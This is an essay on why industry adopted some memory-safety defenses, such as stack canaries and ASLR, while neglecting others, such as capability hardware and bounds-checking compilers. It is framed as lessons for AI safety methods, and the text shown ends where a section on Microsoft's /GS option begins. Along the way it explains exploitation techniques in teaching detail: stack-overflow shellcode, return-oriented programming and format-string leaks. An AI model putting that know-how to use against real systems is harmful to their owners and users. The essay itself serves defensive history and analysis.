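# Why industry adopted some computer security defenses and neglected others, and what this suggests for AI safety methods

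## How memory attacks work and what counts as adoption

Computer security defenses against exploitation keep an attacker from using a mistake in a program to take control of the machine running it. Researchers have proposed such defenses since the 1970s, and most of them address memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. These errors are common in C and C++ programs because both languages leave it to the programmer to check that each access is valid. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in these languages. Industry adopted some of the defenses within a few years of their invention, and others only after decades or in a weakened form. People who work on AI safety have reason to study this record because AI developers now choose among safety methods that also differ in strength and in the resources they require.

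### Memory, pointers and return addresses

A running program keeps its data in a long row of bytes, each with a number called its address. A pointer is a variable that holds an address. A C program can add to a pointer and then read or write at the new address, and nothing checks that this address is still inside the object the pointer originally pointed to.

Two regions of memory matter for most attacks. The heap holds data in blocks that the program requests as it runs. In C, `malloc` reserves a block and `free` gives it back. The stack holds the working data of the functions that are currently running. Each function call adds a frame containing the function's local variables and a return address, which is where in the code the processor should resume when the function ends. On most machines the stack grows toward lower addresses, while a program fills an array toward higher ones. The return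 address lies above the local variables, so a program that writes past the end of a local array can overwrite it (Schreyer, 2026, *CHERI under Fault Injection*).

The function below, adapted from University of Minnesota lecture slides, has this flaw.

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char buffer[50];
    strcpy(buffer, input);
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies bytes until it meets a zero byte, which marks the end of a text in C. It doesn't check the size of `buffer`. If the program runs on a 32-bit machine, the buffer takes up bytes 0 to 49, followed by two bytes of padding, a saved register in bytes 52 to 55, and the return address in bytes 56 to 59. An input of 20 letters does no harm. An input of 60 bytes fills the buffer, overwrites the padding and the saved register, and replaces the return address with its own last four bytes. This has no visible effect until `greet` ends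 and the processor jumps to the address those four bytes form.

An attacker can put machine instructions in the first 56 bytes and the address of the buffer in the last four, provided that neither contains a zero byte, which would stop the copying. The processor then runs these instructions, called injected code or shellcode, with all the privileges of the program. The attacker does not need to know the exact layout. Slides from the University of Chicago show an input that repeats the new return address many times so that one copy lands in the right place. The Morris worm of 1988 made this kind of overflow widely known.

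An overflow on the heap is rarely close to a return address, but it can reach other targets, such as neighboring objects or the memory manager's records of free blocks. All overflows are spatial errors, in which the program goes outside an object's bounds. Temporal errors concern an object's lifetime. The most important is use-after-free, in which a program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it (a dangling pointer). The memory manager then reuses the block for a later request, and the block now holds something else, perhaps text supplied by the attacker. When the program uses the old pointer, it treats that text as the old object. This is especially dangerous in C++, because many objects contain a pointer to a table of functions. The attacker's text can replace that pointer, so that the program looks up its next function in a table whose address the attacker chose.

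A program has memory safety if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to, within each object's bounds and lifetime.

### The six steps of an attack

*SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defenses, breaks memory exploits into a common sequence of steps, so each defense can be classified by the step where it interrupts the attack. The table shows the steps of an attack that takes over what the program executes, using the overflow in `greet` as the example.

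| Step | What happens | In `greet` | Defense that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pointer leaves its object's bounds, or its object ceases to exist | The copying passes byte 49 | Memory safety |
| 2 | The program reads or writes through that pointer | Bytes 50 to 59 change | Memory safety |
| 3 | The access alters something valuable, such as a code address | The return address changes | Protection of code addresses against change |
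| 4 | The new value is one the attacker can use | It is the address of the buffer | Address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads code and data at unpredictable addresses |
| 5 | The processor loads the altered address | `greet` returns | Control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks that each indirect jump, call or return goes to a permitted target; for returns only, a stack canary, a value placed before the return address and checked before the function returns |
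| 6 | Code of the attacker's choice runs | The injected instructions run | DEP, also called W^X, which marks memory so that no page is both writable and executable |

Memory safety prevents the error itself. The defenses at the later steps are mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit.

This sequence can repeat. An overflow may corrupt a second pointer, and when the program uses that pointer, it causes a new memory error at an address the attacker chose. One small flaw can therefore let an attacker read and write almost anywhere in the program's memory. An attack can also succeed without changing a code address. If a program stores the result of a login check in a variable called `isAdmin`, an attacker who overwrites that variable gains an administrator's rights while the program follows its normal path. Such data-only attacks bypass both CFI and DEP.

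Attackers found ways around the mitigations, and two of these recur in the later history. The first is code reuse. DEP stops injected code by preventing the processor from executing pages that hold data, but the program's own code must remain executable, and it contains plenty that an attacker can use. The simplest attack of this kind replaces the return address with the address of an existing library function, such as `system()`, which runs any command it receives. Return-oriented programming (ROP) generalizes this. The attacker looks for gadgets, which are short runs of existing instructions that end in a return, and writes a list of their addresses onto the stack. Each gadget performs a small operation, and its return instruction fetches the next address from the list. Schreyer explains that Intel-type processors make gadgets easier to find because their instructions vary in length, so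 a jump into the middle of one can yield a different, unintended instruction. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that no policy can stop code reuse at the sixth step, because a program has to be able to run its own code. A defense must therefore stop the attack at an earlier step.

ASLR tries to do that at the fourth step, by hiding where the gadgets are. Attackers can get around it with an information leak, a memory error that discloses memory contents. The classic case is a program that passes a user's text to C's `printf` function as the format string. The text `%3$x` makes `printf` print the third integer on the stack. An attacker who learns one address inside a library this way can often work out the rest by simple arithmetic. A leak can also disclose the value of a stack canary. In a shorter version of their survey, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) called leaks the fundamental line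 of attack against every defense that relies on randomness. They noted that browsers make matters worse, since a web page can run a script that exploits a leak and then assembles a gadget chain to fit what the leak disclosed.

### How many vulnerabilities are memory errors

The most quoted figure for the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors is 70%, and it comes from two separate counts. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that memory errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE each year. A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, so this count covers flaws in Microsoft products that someone found and the company fixed. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) added that the proportion had hardly changed in more than a decade, despite better tools and guidance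 for programmers.

The second count is from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety*, a page first published in 2020, analyzed 912 security bugs of high or critical severity that had affected the browser's stable release since 2015. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

Chromium left out the less serious bugs and Microsoft did not, so their figures measure different things. The shares also vary by period and product. Miller (2020), in conference slides on Microsoft's vulnerabilities, listed outside estimates from about 60% of high-severity flaws in Chrome to about 90% of flaws in Android. These figures support only a rough estimate of around two thirds for large C and C++ products through the 2010s.

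The types of memory bug also changed while the total stayed steady. Miller's yearly breakdown lists 31 cases of stack corruption in 2006 and 11 in 2019. Over the same years, heap corruption rose from 37 cases to 130, and use-after-free from 10 to 98. Stack overflows like the one in `greet` are the textbook attack, but they were a small share of the cases by the time Microsoft published its 70% figure.

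These figures don't measure attacks, and most of the vulnerabilities in Miller's data had no known exploitation within 30 days of the fix. Schreyer cites a Google estimate that memory errors made up about 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed, so this class of error looks at least as important by that measure.

More recent figures are lower at some companies. Vander Stoep (2025) reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. CPO Magazine's account of a June 2025 guidance sheet from two US government agencies put Microsoft's share at about 50%, down from about 70% in 2016. But in *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) still described memory errors as the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They confirmed 187 new ones after using three desktop machines to search more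 than 4,000 open-source projects.

### Five stages of adoption

"Adopted" can mean very different things, and a defense may spend ten years between one meaning and the next. Five stages are worth keeping apart:

1. Published: a paper or prototype shows how the defense works.
2. Available as a patch: anyone willing to modify their own compiler or operating system can have it.
3. Shipped as an option: the standard product includes it, but someone must turn it on.
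4. On by default: it is active unless someone turns it off.
5. Enforced everywhere: nobody can turn it off and no program is exempt.

From here on, adoption means the fourth stage, when a defense is on by default. At that stage it starts to protect people who have never heard of it, who are the great majority. The stage can also be dated, because a release that changes a default has a release date, whereas few vendors publish how many customers switched on an option. The fifth stage would be too strict a test. Even DEP fails it, because browsers contain compilers that write new machine code while the browser runs, and that code is briefly on a page that the program can write to.

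Products can adopt the same defense as a default years apart, so one defense can have several adoption dates. A default may also be weak. Szekeres and colleagues found in 2014 that many versions of ASLR left some regions of memory at fixed addresses, which gave attackers all the gadgets they needed. Each adoption date therefore needs a description of what the default protected. Some defenses have no setting to turn on, such as a safer programming language or fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. For these, the nearest equivalent to a default is that a project applies the method to all its new code, or to every release, without a developer having to ask.

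By this measure, industry adopted weaker defenses even though stronger ones had been known for decades. In 2014, according to the same article, stack canaries, DEP and ASLR were the only widely deployed protections against attacks that hijack a program's execution. All three act at the fourth step of an attack or later, and real exploits had defeated each of them. Yet languages that check array bounds are older than C, and by the 1970s engineers had built computers that check memory references in hardware.

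Several obstacles may explain why industry neglected some defenses, and Szekeres and colleagues blamed four. The first was overhead, the extra running time or memory a defense needs, which they also compared across defenses. The second was poor compatibility. A compatible defense protects existing source code without edits (source compatibility) and lets protected code work with libraries that nobody has rebuilt (binary compatibility). The other two were incomplete protection and dependence on compiler changes that the inventors had never released.

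In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (2025), Watson, Baldwin and colleagues put more weight on market failure. Buyers have no common language for requesting memory safety, so vendors see little demand for it. Many of these researchers developed CHERI, a hardware design that is one of the strong defenses they recommend, so they have an interest in the view that only demand is missing. But their paper also makes the delay less puzzling. If, as they say, the strong techniques matured only in the last two decades, some of the long wait was for working technology. They also cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code costs about $1 trillion, and the world has several billion lines of C and C++.

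If overhead and compatibility determined which defenses industry adopted, low-overhead defenses should have become defaults quickly, whether or not they were strong, and a strong defense should have followed soon after someone reduced its overhead. If the market failed, even a finished defense with low overhead would have gone unused until a government, a large customer or a damaging attack forced companies to adopt it.

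## Capability computers, safe C dialects and bounds-checking compilers, 1970 to 2013

During the 1970s several groups built computers around capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry an address and the rights to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966, in a design for an operating system that many programs could share without harming each other.

### How a capability works

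On a capability computer, a program must use a capability to access memory, rather than a bare address as in C. The hardware uses the capability to determine where a region of memory begins, how long it is, and whether the program may read, write or execute its contents.

If the 50-byte `buffer` in the function `greet` begins at address 4096, the program holds a capability with base 4096, length 50 and permission to read and write. To store a byte, the program specifies this capability and an offset, and the hardware checks that the offset is less than the length. Offset 49 passes. When `strcpy` reaches offset 50, the hardware stops the program before it writes the byte, so the return address is not overwritten. This works only if `buffer` has its own capability. If a single capability covers the whole stack, an overflow from one part of the stack into another passes the check.

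The machine must also prevent programs from inventing capabilities. Some machines kept capabilities in separate areas of memory that ordinary data instructions could not write to. Others, including IBM's System/38 of 1978 and the much later CHERI, marked genuine capabilities with a hidden tag. A program can derive a weaker capability from one it holds, such as a read-only version or one that covers half the region, but it cannot derive a stronger one.

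Capability computers provided memory safety as part of a new way to organize the whole computer, because their designers wanted more than protection against overflows. Needham and Walker (1977), in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system*, wrote that each module should have "access to exactly and only that data which are required" for its task. According to Levy's *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* (1984), a general property of these systems was that capabilities named every kind of object in the same way, whether hardware or software provided it.

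### The Cambridge CAP computer

Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes started the CAP project at Cambridge University in 1970, and the machine was in operation from 1976. As Levy explained in *The Cambridge CAP Computer* (1984), a CAP address had three parts: the number of one of 16 capability segments, the position of a capability within that segment, and an offset into the data. A program could address up to 4,096 segments of data.

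A CAP capability pointed to an entry in a list belonging to the running process, and that entry pointed to a capability of the process's parent. The chain continued up to a master program, the only program that held real memory addresses. The designers chose this arrangement so that any process could give memory to its own children without help from the operating system. The hardware narrowed the access rights at every link, so a parent could never give a child more access than it had itself.

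This design required four extra memory reads before an ordinary user program reached the word it wanted. To avoid most of them, CAP had a special store that held up to 64 capabilities together with their final addresses. But this store also had to hold entries for the lists of the process and its parent, and a deep tree of processes would have filled it. In practice CAP used only two levels, and its designers came to think that they had emphasized the tree far too much.

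They had more success with protected procedures. A program could call a protected procedure only through a special capability, and the call replaced 5 of the 16 capability segments, which gave the procedure access to its own private data. Most of the operating system consisted of such procedures. But creating a new one for every object that needed protection took a lot of resources, and the operating system used a less demanding substitute for its own objects.

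CAP had a file system and compilers, and Cambridge used it both for research and as a working service. Levy called it the first successful capability system that a university had built in both hardware and software. So the idea was workable by 1976, but a university machine could not show whether customers would accept the cost.

### What made the Intel 432 slow

Intel began designing the iAPX 432 in 1975 and introduced it in 1981. According to Levy's *The Intel iAPX 432* (1984), designing and laying out its three chips took more than 100 person-years. Everything in the system was an object with its own capability, including running processes and the processors themselves. To reach a byte, the processor read the capability, used one number in it to find a table of objects, used another to find the object's entry in that table, and then fetched the byte. This could take four memory references,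 although small caches on the chip held recent results. Each function call also created a new object that defined what the function could reach. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes, which Intel later reduced to under 100.

By 1983 universities and customers had just over 100 Intel 432 systems, a tiny number for a microprocessor. Levy thought Intel had marketed the 432 before the hardware and software were ready. In published benchmarks, the 432 also took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the period.

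Capability checks on every memory reference seemed the obvious cause of the Intel 432's slowness. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, ran the benchmarks on Intel's simulator, which recorded what the chip did in each cycle. Colwell and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1988, which Smotherman summarizes in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. The table combines the two studies.

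| Cause | Measured or estimated effect | Did capabilities require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that barely optimized | 25 to 35% of throughput lost | No |
| Weaknesses in the instruction set | A further 5 to 10% lost | No |
| Waiting for memory | 25 to 40% of processor time | No, mostly missing registers and caches and a slow connection to memory |
| A protected environment for every function call | One benchmark would run 20% faster if the compiler could choose a plain call | No, Intel could have offered both kinds |
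| Decoding instructions of irregular length | 3% of processor time | No |
| Intel's object-oriented design itself | Slower by a factor of 2 to 3 after the other repairs | Yes, in the form Intel gave it |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, the compiler gave every function its own protected environment even when it didn't need one, which made the slow kind of call far more frequent. The chip also had no registers for data, no data cache, and no way to write a constant other than 0 or 1 inside an instruction, so programs had to fetch almost everything from memory.

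If the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX, and its object-oriented design accounts for a factor of 2 to 3, then everything else accounts for a factor of roughly 3 to 10. This split is rough because the two figures have different baselines. The benchmarks were also small programs, while Intel designed the 432 for large systems written in Ada. But most of the slowness seems to have come from choices that a capability computer could have avoided. Colwell wrote in a 1995 post, which Smotherman reproduces, that the research had convinced him the slowness was not intrinsic to the design philosophy.

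Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion that capabilities were not to blame for the 432's poor performance. He argues that the object model took up space on the chip and that Intel dropped the caches and registers to make room. If so, the commitment to capabilities led to those bad choices. Colwell saw no evidence that Intel shrank the address cache to save space, but that doesn't explain why the chip had no data cache.

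Even on Colwell's more favorable reading, a factor of 2 to 3 is an overhead of 100 to 200%, so a well-made 432 would have been a much better product but still slow. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) described a hobbyist who built a working computer around the chips. The hobbyist's benchmark suggested that their terrible reputation was not entirely deserved.

The 432 also arrived with almost no software. Colwell and colleagues pointed out that the MicroVAX, a new chip compatible with the VAX, could use existing compilers and operating systems from the start. Still, customers sometimes accepted an incompatible processor if it was fast. In the 1980s many designers turned to RISC, which keeps a processor's instructions few and simple. According to *The complex history of Intel i960 RISC* (2023), RISC designers added a feature only if it measurably improved performance. A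 bounds check could hardly pass that test, because it stops attacks rather than making programs faster. Intel combined RISC with some ideas from the 432 in the i960, which it announced in 1988.

### Fat pointers and old libraries

The alternative was to leave the hardware unchanged and have a compiler add the checks. These checks require the bounds of each object. A fat pointer stores the bounds in the pointer itself, so it holds three numbers: the current address, the lowest valid address, and the first address past the end. Before each access, the program checks that the current address is at or above the second number and below the third. If `buffer` occupies addresses 4096 to 4145, the third number is 4146. Byte 50 would be at address 4146, so an attempt to write it fails the check.

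The difficulty begins when such a program exchanges data with code that knows only ordinary pointers. Suppose a program describes a piece of text with a pointer and a length:

```c
struct message {
    char *text;
    int length;
};
```

On a 32-bit machine, an ordinary pointer takes 4 bytes and a fat pointer takes 12. For a 50-byte text starting at address 4096, the two layouts look like this.

| Bytes of the structure | With an ordinary pointer | With a fat pointer |
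|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Address of the text: 4096 | Current address: 4096 |
| 4 to 7 | Length: 50 | Lowest valid address: 4096 |
| 8 to 11 | Not part of the structure | First address past the end: 4146 |
| 12 to 15 | Not part of the structure | Length: 50 |

The program then passes this structure to a library compiled years ago. The library reads the length from bytes 4 to 7, where its compiler put it. It gets 4096 instead of 50 and reads thousands of bytes past the end of the text, so the protection causes the kind of error it was meant to prevent. If the library creates a `message` instead, the protected program mistakes the length for a bound and reads the other bound from whatever lies beyond the structure.

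Developers can recompile the library, if its source code is available, or write conversion code for every function that passes pointers, but neither is always practical. Szekeres and colleagues noted that Windows protects its system libraries against modification, so programs have to work with them as they are.

Cyclone, a safe dialect of C, and CCured, a system that adds checks to C programs, both appeared in 2002 and both used fat pointers. They also required annotations, marks in the source code that give the compiler information it can't infer, such as how the program uses a particular pointer. A company with millions of lines of C needs people who understand each part of the code well enough to add the right annotations, and must then test the result. Szekeres and colleagues judged both systems impractical for large code bases for this reason. They reported that most experts in industry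 thought the same of any defense that required porting or annotating source code.

### Bounds-checking compilers

Other researchers tried to protect unmodified C programs. Their tools keep ordinary pointers and store the bounds separately, for each object or each pointer. Szekeres and colleagues collected the overheads that the tools' developers reported. These figures are only roughly comparable because the developers used different machines and test programs.

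| Tool | Average overhead | Highest overhead in the survey's comparison | Bounds belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Kelly (1997) | 11 to 12 times | Not listed | The object |
| CRED (2004) | About 2 times | Not listed | The object |
| Baggy Bounds (2009) | 60% | 127% | The object |
| SoftBound (2009) | 67% | 150% | The pointer |
| SoftBound with CETS (2010) | 116% | 300% | The pointer |

Jones and Kelly modified the GCC compiler so that a program records every object in a table. Whenever the program calculates a new pointer from an old one, it looks up the object and checks that the new pointer is still inside it. The method is compatible with old libraries because the table describes objects, which stay where they are even when a library changes a pointer. However, the checks made programs run far more slowly.

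In C, a loop over an array often ends with a pointer just past the last element, which is harmless as long as the program does not read or write memory through it. Jones and Kelly allowed for this by adding a byte of padding to each object. Some programs move a pointer further out of bounds and then bring it back, and these still set off false alarms. Regehr, a computer scientist who wrote two widely discussed blog posts on these tools, pointed out that the C standard forbids such pointers. But the programs had always worked, so users blamed the tool for the sudden crashes.

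CRED handled stray pointers properly. It was also much faster, mainly because it checked only character arrays. This was a sensible place to start, since outside text often goes into them, but it left overflows in all other arrays undetected. Dhurjati and colleagues kept the checks on other data and reduced the overhead to around 120% by dividing memory into pools, each with its own small table.

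Baggy Bounds uses extra memory to save time. It rounds the size of each object up to a power of two and places the object at a multiple of that size. The 50-byte `buffer` takes up 64 bytes, from address 4096 to 4159. Given a pointer to address 4130, the program finds the start of the object by setting the last six binary digits to zero, which gives 4096. The table needs to store only the number 6, because 2 to the power of 6 is 64. An overflow into bytes 50 to 63 goes unnoticed but does no harm, because nothing else is there. In the worst case, nearly half the space is padding, as when an object of 65 bytes occupies 128.

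All the tools that attach bounds to objects miss overflows inside an object. Suppose a structure contains a user's name followed by the variable `isAdmin`. A name that is too long overwrites `isAdmin`, but the check passes because the write stays within the structure. The tools can't simply forbid such writes, because C allows a program to move a pointer across a whole structure, for instance to fill it with zeros. They also miss a use-after-free once the program has reused the memory for a new object.

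SoftBound gave each pointer its own bounds, so it could detect an overflow from one field of a structure into another. It stores the bounds in a separate table rather than in the pointer, as fat pointers do, so the layout of the program's data does not change. It checks the bounds whenever the program uses the pointer, and its developers formally proved that this detects every spatial error, assuming that every part of the program is protected. If a library compiled without SoftBound points an existing pointer to a new block of memory, it doesn't update the table. The table still describes the old block, so the next check of the pointer stops the program even though the access is valid.

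CETS added temporal safety. It gives each object a unique number when the program creates it and records in a central table whether that number is still valid. Each pointer carries the number of its object. After `free`, the number becomes invalid, and any remaining pointer with that number fails its check even if a new object occupies the same memory. CETS alone increases running time by 48%. By 2010, the two tools together provided full memory safety for existing C code without edits to the source, but programs took on average a little more than twice as long to run.

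### Why these tools stayed unused

The simplest explanation is that the tools made programs too slow. Szekeres and colleagues found that defenses with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely gained wide adoption, and some people in industry put the limit at 5%. Every tool in the table has a far higher overhead.

But the slowdown depends on what the program does. Regehr, in *Why Isn't C Memory Safe Yet?*, noted that Baggy Bounds reduced the throughput of the Apache web server by only 8%. A server spends much of its time waiting for disks and networks, and the checks don't lengthen those waits. Regehr said he would gladly use a slower PDF reader if it had no memory errors. He suspected that people are bad at estimating the harm from undiscovered vulnerabilities, whereas they notice a slowdown immediately.

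One of Regehr's readers reasonably replied that developers who can accept a 60% slowdown can write in Java or C#, which are memory-safe by design, so the programs still in C should be mostly those where speed matters. Regehr answered that much C code was written when computers were slower and no longer needs to be in C, but nobody has the resources to rewrite it. A checking compiler would suit such code.

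The effort of porting code explains less. It counted against Cyclone and CCured, but companies also did not adopt Baggy Bounds or SoftBound, which needed no changes to source code.

Comparing Baggy Bounds with Write Integrity Testing (WIT) helps separate the effect of speed from the problem of old libraries. WIT works out in advance which objects each instruction may write to and blocks all other writes. This is weaker than memory safety, since it does not check reads or detect use-after-free, but its average overhead in the survey's comparison was only 10%. It does not work with unprotected libraries, which trigger false alarms, and it has to analyze a program together with all its libraries. Baggy Bounds had good compatibility but an overhead of 60%. By 2013 neither was in practical use. Either obstacle may therefore have been enough to stop a defense, although two cases can't settle it,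 and WIT's overhead was already about the most industry would tolerate.

The remaining explanation is that the tools were never finished products. Several were not publicly available when Szekeres and colleagues compared them. Regehr guessed that the tools had problems their papers left out, such as instability, false alarms and incompatibility with developers' other tools, though he thought people probably exaggerated these problems.

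Jung, Ritter and Hack (2025) give this guess some support in *Compiler-Based Memory Safety Instrumentations in Practice*. They investigated why so few of the existing tools have users, studying SoftBound and Low-Fat Pointers, a later method that arranges objects in memory so that a pointer's address alone reveals the bounds. Both methods rest on seemingly minor simplifying assumptions about how C programs behave, which often led to error reports where the program had done nothing wrong. A company has little reason to adopt a tool that makes its working product crash, even if the tool is proven to catch every overflow. They also built a common framework for both methods so that they could compare speed and protection fairly.

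It is harder to say whether poor quality kept users away or the lack of users kept quality poor. Academic researchers get credit for new methods but little for years spent repairing old ones, and companies have no reason to pay for repairs to tools they don't use. In 2013 Regehr proposed that a major open-source system such as Ubuntu turn on the best available tool by default, which he expected would bring it many users and then rapid improvement. A reader of his earlier post had already described the obstacle, which was that compiler maintainers would face public anger over slower programs and personally gain very little from better security.

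The 2013 survey's lead author replied to Regehr that it was too soon. He wrote that tools like SoftBound with CETS made programs 2 to 4 times slower, and that the faster tools gave only partial protection. Regehr came to favor another commenter's guess that memory safety for C was worthwhile only with help from hardware. Intel announced such hardware, called MPX, the same year.

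## Stack canaries from research prototype to compiler default, 1998 to 2014

Stack canaries avoid both obstacles that stopped the bounds-checking compilers. They add only a few instructions to a function call, and protected code works with libraries compiled without them. Even so, GCC, the main compiler for Linux, did not offer them in a standard release until eight years after the first paper on them.

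In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published step-by-step instructions for exploiting stack overflows. Crispin Cowan writes in *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective* that attackers had made little use of the technique before then, but that it soon became rampant. In January 1998 his group at the Oregon Graduate Institute presented StackGuard, a modified GCC that gives every function a canary. An intern had written the prototype in a few days, with fewer than 100 lines of changes.

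### The check on entry and exit

Every function begins with instructions that set up its frame and ends with instructions that remove it. StackGuard extended the first set to place the canary and the second to check it. Compilers still do essentially the same. Slides from the University of Virginia show the instructions for a 64-bit Intel-type processor, slightly simplified here:

```
# on entry
mov  %fs:0x28, %rax      # fetch the original canary
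mov  %rax, 0x18(%rsp)    # put a copy on the stack
xor  %eax, %eax          # clear the register

# on exit
mov  0x18(%rsp), %rax    # load the copy
xor  %fs:0x28, %rax      # compare it with the original
jne  fail                # if they differ, end the program
ret
```

The program keeps the original canary at `%fs:0x28`, outside the stack. The exclusive-or (`xor`) of the original and the copy is zero only if they are equal, so any change to the copy sends the program to the failure routine.

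In the function `greet`, StackGuard would put the canary in bytes 56 to 59 and move the return address up to bytes 60 to 63. An input long enough to reach the return address has to overwrite the canary first. The program then stops, because the overflow may have changed other data too. An attacker can still crash a server this way but can't take it over.

An attacker who knows the canary can write the correct value back during the overflow. The first prototype used a fixed number, which made this easy. Wagle and Cowan (2003), in *StackGuard: Simple Stack Smash Protection for GCC*, described three better kinds:

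- A terminator canary consists of characters that end a text in various C functions, including the zero byte. An attacker who includes the zero byte in the input makes `strcpy` stop before it reaches the return address. This doesn't help against `memcpy`, which copies a set number of bytes whatever they contain.
- A random canary is a number that the program chooses when it starts. It works against `memcpy` too, but fails if an information leak discloses the number.
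- An XOR canary is the exclusive-or of a random number and the return address. If the random number is 1100 and the address is 1010, the program stores 0110. Suppose an attacker changes the address to 1001 without touching the canary. On exit the program combines 0110 with 1001, gets 1111 instead of 1100, and stops.

Cowan's group added the XOR canary in 1999, after someone using the name Emsi found a way around the other two. In `greet`, the saved register in bytes 52 to 55 is the frame pointer, which helps the program find the calling function's frame. An overflow could change this pointer without reaching the canary. The program would then read its next return address from a fake frame the attacker had built on the heap. The 2003 version of StackGuard moved the canary below the frame pointer.

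None of these canaries protects the other local variables, since an overflow can reach them without touching the canary. The check also misses errors on the heap, and it comes too late if the function uses a corrupted pointer before returning. Cowan's group knew about these limits. When the security researcher Steve Bellovin recalled an early version of Unix that stored its "logged in" flag next to an input buffer, Cowan (1997) agreed that StackGuard protected only the return address.

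### Tests and overhead in 1998

*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) tested real exploits on eight vulnerable programs. Each exploit gave the attacker a command shell on the unprotected program and failed once the program was recompiled with canaries. The attacks on SuperProbe and Perl did not target a return address, and failed only because StackGuard happened to shift the layout of memory. Adjusted versions of both worked. In a third program the flaw was in the C library, so protecting it meant recompiling the library as well.

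StackGuard also had a stronger variant called MemGuard, which made return addresses read-only while a function ran. Its faster version used four special registers of the Pentium processor to protect the four most recent return addresses. It stopped the SuperProbe attack properly but slowed programs enormously.

| Test | Overhead with canaries | Overhead with the faster MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A single call to a very short function | 69 to 125% | 5,400 to 8,800% |
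| `ctags`, a small program that indexes source code | 42 to 80% | 1,000 to 1,100% |
| The GCC compiler itself | 7% | 214% |

The `ctags` result is far above the 10% that industry usually tolerates. Cowan and colleagues replied that only programs with administrator privileges needed canaries, and that such programs use little processor time. Wagle and Cowan later reported that the overhead for the Apache web server and the OpenSSH login program was too small to measure reliably, and Szekeres and colleagues rated the overhead of canaries as negligible in 2013.

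Cowan's group rebuilt all of Red Hat Linux with StackGuard and released the result as Immunix. Immunix users therefore had canaries on by default from the late 1990s, but Immunix had few users.

### StackGuard and ProPolice at GCC

*Re: StackGouard* (1998), a reply on GCC's mailing list to a user who had asked for StackGuard, said that GCC could include it if someone contributed it with the legal papers. But the reply called the approach limited, because many exploits change data other than the return address.

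Hiroaki Etoh of IBM's Tokyo research laboratory then wrote his own version, ProPolice. Etoh (2000) offered it to GCC in *announcement of machine independent stack protection code*. The developer Geoff Keating objected that it was a large, complex patch "for a feature of limited usefulness", and that full bounds checking already did the same job more generally. Ichikawa (2000) answered that nobody would care about StackGuard if bounds checking had solved the problem satisfactorily, and the history of the bounds-checking tools supports this answer.

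The two patches differed in more than size.

| | StackGuard, 2003 version | ProPolice |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the compiler | Partly in the code for each processor type, which lays out the stack | Entirely in the code that all processor types share |
| Functions protected | All | Those with character arrays above a minimum size |
| Canary | Terminator | Random |
| Local variables | Order unchanged | Arrays moved next to the canary |

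With the arrays placed above the other variables, an overflow runs into the canary instead of a variable such as `isAdmin`. This partly answers the 1998 objection, although it can't protect a variable in the same structure as the array.

ProPolice's place in the compiler also reduced upkeep. Changes inside GCC had twice forced Cowan's group to rewrite StackGuard completely, and each new processor type needed its own code. ProPolice was supposed to work on every processor without changes. But *The story of Propolice* (Vallat, 2025) describes how developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its emphasis on security, found in 2002 that it failed on several older and 64-bit processors. The developers gave Etoh remote access to their machines, and he fixed one fault after another. OpenBSD turned ProPolice on by default on December 2, 2002.

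Theo de Raadt, who led OpenBSD, gave his reasons for choosing ProPolice in a mailing-list exchange with Cowan, *Re: Buffer overflow prevention* (2003). He praised ProPolice's reordering of variables, the range of processors it supported and Etoh's eagerness to help. He complained that StackGuard had never exposed ordinary bugs, whereas ProPolice had found many, including two overflows in OpenBSD's kernel, the core of the system. Those bugs turned up only after OpenBSD adopted ProPolice, so they can't explain the choice, but they gave OpenBSD's developers a reason to keep it. De Raadt insisted that such defenses "must be automatic and always on", because nearly everyone keeps the default settings.

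Cowan's group, by then the company Immunix, formally proposed StackGuard to GCC in May 2003. The patch was small, as GCC's developers wanted, but unfinished. Wagle and Cowan acknowledged that it seemed to cause faulty code in one C library function, and that they had not completed their speed and security tests. They also had not finished assigning the copyright to the Free Software Foundation, which holds the rights to GCC. In August, Cowan (2003) wrote that Immunix was still trying to meet GCC's criteria. It seems more likely that Immunix never finished the work than that GCC's developers rejected the patch outright.

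GCC's developers did not want Etoh's code, ProPolice, either. In a January 2005 message quoted by Hellwig (2005), Jakub Jelinek, who worked on GCC, wrote that ProPolice's ideas were worth implementing but that "the current implementation is bad". That year Richard Henderson of Red Hat wrote a replacement. Asked whether it was based on ProPolice, Henderson (2005) replied, "Logically. It's a complete rewrite." Henderson's version kept the random canary and the reordering but needed far less code. According to Vallat, nobody objected this time, and GCC 4.1 included it as an option in February 2006.

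This delay ended mainly because an experienced GCC developer, whose employer sold Linux, wrote the feature in a form that the other developers were willing to maintain. Overhead can't explain the delay, because canaries were already fast enough for whole operating systems years earlier. Academic credit had gone to the original idea, and GCC never used the patch that Etoh had spent five years on. But OpenBSD's experience with that patch showed that a complete system could run with canaries on many kinds of processor.

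### Microsoft's /GS option

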